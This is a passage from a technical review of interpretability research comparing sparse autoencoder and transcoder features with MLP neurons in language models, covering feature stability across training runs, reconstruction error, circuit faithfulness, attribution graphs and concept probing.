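Neuron features also tend to fire when their neurons are strongly active. The median AUC was about 0.98, where AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't. The features fired only about a third as often as their neurons, even when a neuron counted as firing only if it was among the 32 strongest. Under the modest reading, this is how a denoised neuron should behave.

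A feature can write nearly the same thing to the residual stream as a neuron, though, and still fire on different tokens. Among features whose decoders had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a neuron, those with an encoder cosine between 0.3 and 0.5 had a median AUC of only about 0.61. Ye and colleagues compared neurons and transcoder latents using only output directions, so some of the pairs they matched may not fire together.

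### How close is a cosine of 0.7?

A cosine of 0.7 would be extraordinary for two random directions, but it still allows a large difference in what two features do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a useful formula for this. Suppose one feature adds the vector zd on each token, and another adds z′d′, where d and d′ have length one. If we replace the first feature with the second, the total squared error, relative to the first feature's own size, is

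1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². If c is 0.7 and the features fire in perfect proportion (ρ = 1), at least 51% of the first feature's squared contribution is still wrong. An error of 25% or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87.

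A neuron feature that barely passes the 0.7 cutoff is therefore a rough copy of its neuron's contribution. Many match more closely, but we can't tell from the count alone how many could replace their neurons.

Li tested substitutions of this kind on image models, using pairs of SAEs trained from different random starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, Li found its match in the other, removed each separately, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the relative squared difference between the two effects was at most 25%. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with frozen random decoder directions. In a preliminary experiment, the cutoff that best predicted success was a decoder cosine of 0.96, with an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. This is much stricter than the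 cutoffs researchers normally use to count shared features.

### Which features come back in a second run?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the features an SAE learns depend on its random initialization. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

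Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs. For larger SAEs on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones were also clear. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description had a detection score of 0.91. Its nearest counterpart in the second SAE responded to punctuation and short linking words, and that description scored 0.46. A single training run can therefore miss readable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

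The size of the problem depends on the SAE and its training. One study found less agreement when SAEs had more latents or more of them active, and more agreement with longer training or an L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a benefit from the L1 penalty. On GPT-2, 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE with this penalty were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. But the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. More training helped up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

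Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced this instability in synthetic data, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane in every run but divided it differently each time.

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that about 65% of a larger SAE's features resembled a feature in the smaller one, and the other 35% were new. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the nearest feature in an SAE half its size was for words like "suggest" and "report", with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Adding the new features to the smaller SAE one at a time almost always improved its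 reconstruction, but adding the similar ones usually made it worse because they duplicated information it already had. A larger SAE therefore learns some new information and also divides some of the old information more finely.

If the network's neurons anchor some features, those features should reappear in every training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active features. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities to it were both above 0.7.

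| Features in each transcoder | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest transcoders, 78% of shared features were neuron features. Making the transcoders about 30 times wider roughly doubled the number of shared features, to about 2% of the dictionary. The researchers also trained two SAEs on the same layer's output and used a looser definition of a neuron feature (cosines above 0.5). There, 83% of neuron features reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the others.

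This is good evidence that neurons anchor many of the features that TopK training finds reliably, but the pattern doesn't hold for every design. With JumpReLU transcoders of about 262,000 features, runs shared 67,000 features but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 reappeared without matching any one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features. Superposition could have hidden them, as the strong reading predicts, or the features could reflect regularities in the text.

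### How much depends on the starting point?

A feature that doesn't match a neuron may still be close to its own random starting direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 features before and after training. The encoder directions of features that matched a neuron had typically become perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many had a cosine above 0.8.

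Korznikov and colleagues proposed that small adjustments to random directions account for most of an SAE's improvement, and this result partly supports that idea. But the learned part of the median feature is larger (length 0.88) than the part that remains from initialization (0.48). In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same scale of starting weights, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their initial directions, including those that didn't match neurons.

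The researchers then initialized the encoder directions to the neurons, with a little noise added, instead of at random. After training, 92% of features had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. For decoder directions, the shares were 93% and 12%. With 32 active features, the variance left unexplained was 0.209 with the neuron start and 0.195 with the random one.

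Training can therefore produce two very different dictionaries that reconstruct the layer about equally well. So the number of neuron features in a transcoder depends on how the transcoder was initialized as well as on the network. For the same reason, a shortage of neuron features in a narrow transcoder is weak evidence that the missing neurons are unimportant.

### Agreement with the layer's computation

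A transcoder could predict an MLP's output well while relying on different aspects of the input. To check, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes when we slightly change each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it has a simple form:

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the active features, and eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder directions of feature i. We can flatten this matrix and the MLP's matrix into vectors and take the cosine between them.

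In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the other features alone. In later layers, an equal number of the MLP's own strongest neurons matched its Jacobian better than the transcoder did. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a feature combining several neurons should still contribute to the match if it captures real structure in the layer, so they take the other features' low score as evidence that most of them don't capture such structure.

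The result is a serious problem for using these transcoders to explain how a layer works. However, the Jacobian describes only changes small enough to leave the same features active. A feature that detects a particular phrase might have most of its effect by switching on when the phrase appears, and the Jacobian doesn't measure that effect.

The researchers also kept only the strongest neurons in MLP layers and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Pruning alone worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B the remaining neurons reconstructed the layer's output worse than a constant would. After the researchers trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although reconstruction was still much worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.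 The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to preserve the model's predictions but didn't do the same for the public transcoders.

Their case studies also suggest that the network uses many neuron features. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for a character's position in a line of text each followed the activity of a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work by Feucht and colleagues had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output, and the decoders of 63 closely matched neurons. Removing all 87 features reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94% to 31%, close to the 24% that remained after removing the 28 neurons.

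They consider the other 24 features artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 well-matched features left accuracy at 75%, and removing the other 24 as well brought it down to 31%. So the 24 probably do contribute, and the well-matched features can compensate when only those 24 are missing.

A network can also reproduce a layer without copying its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs to imitate one of the gated MLPs in Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same width matched 73% of the original neurons. A copy one-eighth as wide matched fewer than 1% but still explained about 85% of the variance. In a narrower copy, several neurons could together replace one original neuron that none of them resembled. Similarly, an unmatched transcoder feature could help approximate the layer well, even if it means little by itself.

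### Where neurons are the wrong units

Matching the neurons is desirable only if the neurons are good units. *Sparse Transformer* also shows how they might not be. The researchers trained an ordinary dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined features for body parts, expressions of time and two kinds of word that follow "they" or "together". If the MLPs in ordinary language models similarly compress many sparse features, a transcoder that copies their neurons will copy the mixtures too.

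Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to measure how much individual neurons mix different concepts. They gave a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new passage belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range.

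Even a neuron's stronger activations can cover several topics. The researchers took about 4,000 of the highest activations for each of 50 neurons and grouped them by which other neurons were active at the same time. When shown examples from two groups for the same neuron, a language model assigned new passages to the right group 93% of the time. Separating these topics requires information from other neurons, but not necessarily a transcoder. Simple k-means clustering produced groups that were about as easy to tell apart (93.3%) as those based on a transcoder's features (93.7%).

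The clearest advantage of learned features is in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished it from near misses, such as "health" without "public" before it. The passage that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the word pair for 75.6% of pairs, compared with none for the chosen neuron.

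The gain is real but varied a lot. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder succeeded on 21.7% of pairs and an ordinary TopK transcoder on 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Having more units may also help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that has far more neurons per layer but uses only some of them on each token. Its neurons succeeded on 20.1% of pairs without a transcoder.

The same experiment shows why a unit that predicts a concept well may not represent it. Classifiers using eight neurons from one layer reached an average AUC of about 0.98 or more on these word pairs, although almost none of the best single neurons responded most strongly to them. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron outperformed the best transcoder feature on average in all eight models tested, with average AUCs of 0.854 and 0.832 in Gemma 3 4B, for example. These scores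 show that neurons carry the information, but not that a person reading a neuron's top passages would recognise the concept.

Another example shows how a transcoder can combine neurons into something clearer. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three neurons responded to the word, and none of them was specific to it:

- One fired on both "red" and "transparent".
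- One fired on many colours and on the word "color".
- One fired on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

One of their TopK transcoders had features whose strongest activations were only on "red". The decoder direction of one was approximately

0.68n₁ + 0.38n₂ + 0.15n₃ + 0.09n₄

where n₁ and n₂ are the output directions of the red-and-transparent neuron and the colour neuron. The other two neurons respond to the letter R and to similar-sounding words such as "rid" and "rip". This combination had a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The colour neuron helps distinguish "red" from "transparent", which no threshold on the first neuron could do.

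This example fits the strong reading, since training found a clearer direction than any single neuron's. The direction can still be described simply in terms of the network's own neurons, so the transcoder found it by recombining them. However, this evidence comes from one prompt and one transcoder. A public transcoder for the same model had only neuron features in the corresponding part of the circuit, and one of them still mixed "red" with "transparent".

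### Why did so few of Claude's latents match neurons?

Templeton and colleagues found that most of the latents they checked in Claude 3 Sonnet had no strongly correlated neuron. They counted each latent once, however often it fired, which explains much of the apparent conflict with neuron features making up half of all firings. Counted this way, more than 90% of the features in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder don't match a neuron either, even with the looser cutoff.

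The two studies also looked at different places in the network. A latent in the middle of Claude's residual stream can combine the outputs of neurons in several layers, so it has no particular reason to match one of them. A transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP layer, and copying that layer's neurons is a natural way to do so. Neuron features are also usually most common in the second half of a model.

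The type of dictionary probably matters too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained SAEs on MLP outputs and found that 4.4% of features matched a neuron with a cutoff of only 0.5. These features accounted for 19% of firings. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test SAEs on the residual stream, so we can't infer from their results how many of Claude's most active latents are close to neurons.

Some of Claude's unmatched latents could still be denoised neurons that the correlations missed, but Templeton and colleagues' manual check makes this unlikely for most of them.

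## Which units explain the model's behaviour more faithfully?

An SAE can make a unit easier to understand by removing weak readings, but the network may be using them. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength 3 and 50 others at strength 0.1, all at right angles to one another. An SAE that keeps only the strong feature loses about 5% of the activation's squared length. But if a neuron in the next layer adds up the 50 weak features, each of which looks like interference on its own, its input falls from 5 to 0.

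Researchers check faithfulness in two main ways. They can put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse the predictions get, or they can pick a small set of units and test whether those units alone produce a particular behaviour.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE misses is

ε(x) = x − x̂

The activation x predicts much of this error, which we would not expect if the error were random noise on top of a well-reconstructed signal. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps from x to the error on 150,000 activations and checked them on another 97,000. The maps predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its squared length, though results varied between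 SAEs, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length.

Shrinkage alone does not explain why a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation x. If an SAE made every activation 10% too short, the error would be exactly 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly, but the cosine between the predicted error and x would be 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.5. They conclude that there are large regions of activation space that SAEs mostly fail to learn.

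The other half of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same L0 had a smaller total error, but the part that a linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size. New SAEs trained on this nonlinear part left more of the variance unexplained than SAEs trained on the linear part (59% versus 54%), and their latents scored about five percentage points lower on autointerpretation. The researchers suspect that much of the nonlinear part isn't made of features that a bigger SAE would find.

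The encoder's amortisation gap contributes to what these SAEs miss, but it is not the main cause either. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit that searches for a good sparse code for each input. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

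When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Gurnee had earlier found that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, later studies found no such difference when they compared SAE errors with changes in the direction between two real activations. A likely reason is that random vectors mostly point in directions the model doesn't use, while SAE errors lie in directions it does.

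### How much worse the model predicts

The best-known measure of this damage is from 2024, when Gao and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Delisle and Tan provide newer figures for nine smaller open models. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by about 0.08 to 0.24 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). That increase in uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 8% to 27% more equally likely tokens, since e^0.08 ≈ 1.08 and e^0.24 ≈ 1.27.

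These SAEs were small, with four times as many latents as the residual stream has coordinates, and were trained on only 5 million tokens of text. Larger ones would probably do less damage. But the figures are for a single layer, and errors can build up when researchers replace several layers at once.

Part of the damage to the model's predictions came from the activations' main direction of variance. Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the damage by up to 44%. In this case, the best reconstruction combined SAE latents with one raw direction.

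Their experiments also show why deleting a latent can be a misleading test of whether the model uses it. In the earlier example, two latents are tilted 60 degrees to either side of the main direction, and both have values of 1. Their sideways parts, each with a length of 0.87, cancel. If we delete one latent, the other's sideways part remains, and the model receives a signal that was never in the original activation.

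In four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm and removed only the part of each latent's contribution at right angles to the main direction. On average, this did 88% to 100% as much harm as removing the whole latent. Researchers who choose latents by the effect of removing them may therefore select some that matter only because of how the SAE divided up the activation.

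### Measuring a circuit

A circuit's nodes are units such as neurons or latents, usually at particular token positions, and its edges are the influences between them. To test a circuit, researchers need a number m that measures the behaviour. For a sentence that begins "The parents…", m could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".

They then switch off everything outside the circuit, usually by mean ablation, which sets each unit to its average value over a dataset. If M is the whole model, C the circuit, M∖C everything else and ∅ the model with every node ablated, the two standard measures are

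faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where each m is an average over test examples. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit produces alone, so the ideal is 1. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit, so the ideal, confusingly, is 0. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.2, its faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. If the rest of the model gives 1.4 without it, its completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

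Mean ablation makes the test easier to pass. If every sentence in the dataset has the same structure, the average values still contain everything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what differs, which here is whether the subject is singular or plural.

### The case for latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these measures to compare SAE latents with raw units in Pythia-70M. Their test was subject-verb agreement, in four versions:

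| Structure | Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Fewer than 100 latents were enough to explain most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few latents eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the latents as significantly more interpretable.

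The result from Marks and colleagues became influential evidence that latents are better units for explaining behaviour, but they define a neuron as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. They applied SAEs to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and compared the latents with the coordinates at those sites. None of these sites has a privileged basis, so the study didn't test hidden MLP neurons.

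The latent circuits also benefited from error nodes. Marks and colleagues treated the SAE's error at each site and token as its own node, so a circuit could include what the latents had missed. One error node in Pythia-70M contains 512 numbers but counts as a single unit. The researchers acknowledge that this makes comparisons with neurons unfair, and they also report results without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

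The circuits that people examined also differ from the ones that scored well. To keep the number of nodes manageable, Marks and colleagues interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause. The circuit follows a sensible procedure in which some latents detect the subject's number and others carry it past the end of the clause. But its faithfulness was only 0.21, as Shi and colleagues also point out, so most of the behaviour came from outside the circuit.

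### Circuits of hidden neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with hidden MLP neurons included. For each of the four agreement tasks, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many latents as the activations had coordinates. As in the earlier study, SAE circuits could include error nodes.

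Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, with similar faithfulness and completeness. Only a matrix multiplication separates the two sites, but it can spread one neuron's signal across many coordinates. If a single neuron detects a plural subject, its output vector will generally have non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, so a circuit may need thousands of output coordinates to represent a signal that one hidden neuron carries.

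At first, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits because of the method for choosing nodes. Changing each node and rerunning the model would take too long, so researchers estimate each node's effect from gradients. Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, which moves a node's value in steps from one sentence's value to the other's and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues note that this can be noisy in deep models, and in their setup it took ten backward passes.

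They replaced it with RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention pattern and the scaling in layer normalisation, as constants fixed at their values on the current input. A node's score is then

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x is the original sentence, x′ is the version with the other subject number, and the gradient comes from the simplified model.

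In a gated MLP, multiplying the input by its gradient counts the input's effect on a neuron twice. If the nonlinearity is treated as multiplication by a constant s, the neuron's value is h = s·g·u, where g and u are two linear projections of the input. This method counts the effect once through g and once through u, so with s = 1, g = 3 and u = 2, the contributions add up to 12 although the neuron's value is 6. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient wherever g and u are multiplied.

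With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, a very small share of the roughly 459,000 that Llama 3.1 8B has for every token. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, so the gap between them and neurons closed. It didn't help SAEs on the residual stream. The researchers used RelP's simplified model only to choose the nodes and measured the circuits' scores on the original model, so RelP's approximations can't have inflated the scores.

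Hidden neurons also did best when the researchers chose nodes without using the paired sentences, which is closer to how people would study behaviour in ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, hidden neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs (about 100 times smaller in the 2B model), close in size to those from SAEs. Increasing the 2B model's SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference to circuit size.

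These results remove most of the original evidence that SAEs give smaller circuits, because the old comparison used the wrong raw units. But the results cover only one grammatical skill, and a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. In the task with prepositional phrases, the highest-scoring neuron fires positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another important neuron is negative on plural subjects in English, while the automatic description of its positive side mentions the Portuguese word "podem". Arora and colleagues could relate both neurons to grammatical number only by looking closely at examples of each neuron's positive and negative activations.

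### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits can explain more than grammar, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features, so the task was a good test of whether neurons would lead to a similar explanation.

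For the Dallas question, RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the feature groups Anthropic had found in a different model.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

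Across 50 questions of this kind, multiplying the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group by a number between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that the model has a separate step for going from a state to its capital, and that an individual neuron plays a large part in it.

The case study is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the whole answer. The researchers selected them by hand because their descriptions made sense, chose a multiplier for each group, and left 12 other neurons out of their circuits. Some labels are also imprecise, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The researchers didn't build circuits for the same questions from learned features in Llama, so we can't compare the two kinds of unit directly here.

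Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group and describe neurons, and have since published ADAG, an automated system for doing this. The number of connections is also a problem, since a circuit defined by its edges needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness on the agreement tasks.

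### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

Latents from ordinary SAEs have a different problem in circuits. A signal from a latent before an MLP to one after it passes through all of the layer's neurons, so the strength of the connection depends on what else is in the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed transcoders as a solution. A transcoder bypasses these neurons, so the connection from one feature to a later one through the residual stream has a fixed strength, the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons disagree on whether transcoders or SAEs give the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and that researchers may tune their own method more carefully.

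*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed this into the method that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces all of the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

This replacement is far from exact. For a small 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. These were all prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

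To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing error back at every layer and fix the attention patterns at their original values, which makes the output exactly match the real model's on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features influence one another and the output. The errors appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no explanation themselves. In one prompt, a user had disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

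The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder over a separate transcoder for each layer is simplicity. In one comparison, the average path from the input to the output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues also report a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the input without going through error nodes. In another example, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the separate ones.

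### The neuron baselines

Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with hidden neurons, setting every neuron with an activation below a cutoff to zero and trying many cutoffs. Both kinds of transcoder gave a substantially better trade-off between sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability than neurons did. This seems to contradict the result from Llama, where neurons did as well as SAEs.

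Arora and colleagues object that this baseline selects neurons by how active they are rather than by how much they affect the output. A neuron with a value of 0.5 may determine whether the model writes "is" or "are", even when a neuron with a value of 10 has no effect on that choice. They say it would be fairer to run Anthropic's tracing method on the neurons themselves, without a threshold, and that Ameisen and colleagues don't report doing this.

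The two tests also differ in how much the chosen units have to supply. In the agreement tasks, mean ablation supplies everything the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons have to supply only one fact. A replacement for all the MLPs has to preserve everything the model needs to predict the next token of any text. A few neurons could therefore control each behaviour even though no small set chosen by activation alone can replace a whole layer.

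Shabalin and Piotrowski later built attribution graphs from both kinds of unit. Using 30 prompts, they compared the graphs' replacement scores, which measure how much influence passes through features instead of errors. With the same number of active units, between 10 and 100 per token, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't. So learned features can leave less of the computation unexplained, depending on how they are trained. The scores don't measure whether those features work as the original layer does, and in the Jacobian comparison the same researchers found that the features that did mostly resembled neurons.

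The graphs often contained the same units. In the last third of the layers, features that closely match a neuron made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. They also used a neuron-only graph to find units related to distress and apology in Gemma 3 27B. Ameisen and colleagues had predicted that graphs of raw neurons would produce useful findings, but considered learned features worth the extra resources.

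### Does the replacement work the same way?

A transcoder can produce the right output through steps that differ from the model's. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide real steps, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts, because one feature that writes to several layers is penalised less than a separate feature in each.

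One test for this problem made the same change to the real model and to the version with errors added back. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, and larger transcoders were no better. However, the influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about which features matter, but less reliable for predicting exactly what a change will do.

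Neurons avoid part of this problem because changing a neuron changes the model itself, with no reconstruction in between. The estimated connections between neurons can still be wrong, since RelP also treats attention patterns as fixed. Neither method explains why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised that option as correct.

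One response is to learn sparse units for attention as well. Neuronpedia now hosts graphs of this kind from the research group OpenMOSS, including one for the Dallas question in Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs add attention nodes to the transcoder features, so they could help answer questions that a graph of only MLP units can't, whether those units are neurons or learned features.

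## Which serve better for detecting and steering known concepts?

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use examples with and without it to compute a direction from whole activation vectors, usually by taking the difference of means or training a linear probe. This direction is a stronger raw-activation baseline to compare with an SAE latent than a single neuron is.

### How to compute a direction from labelled examples

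The difference of means w for bridges is the average activation vector on texts about bridges minus the average on other texts. To detect bridges in a new text, we project its activation vector h onto w. To steer the model towards bridges, we add αw to its activations as it generates text, where α sets the strength.

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability of the concept from a weighted sum of the coordinates:

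p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and w then serves as the direction.

A probe and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The concept adds 1 to the first, and the formality of the text, which is unrelated to the concept, adds the same varying amount s to both. If formal texts are equally common with and without the concept, formality cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, and the difference of means is (1, 0). Projecting onto this direction gives the concept plus s, which is a noisy reading. A probe can learn the direction (1, −1), along which s cancels and the reading is exact. But steering with (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Here the probe's direction is better for detection, and the difference of means is better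 for steering. An SAE can have separate encoder and decoder directions for much the same reason.

Training an SAE requires no labels, but using one to detect a known concept, such as bridges, still involves finding the right latent among thousands. That search takes either labelled examples or reliable descriptions of the latents.

### Detection on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. For the raw activations, they tried logistic regression and four other standard classifiers.

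For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, as if they had to commit to a method in advance. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have overstated the SAEs' performance. They ran this procedure first with only the raw methods available and then with SAE probes as well. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

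The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, since a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions.

They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A person reading the English passages that activated it most would have considered it a nearly perfect detector.

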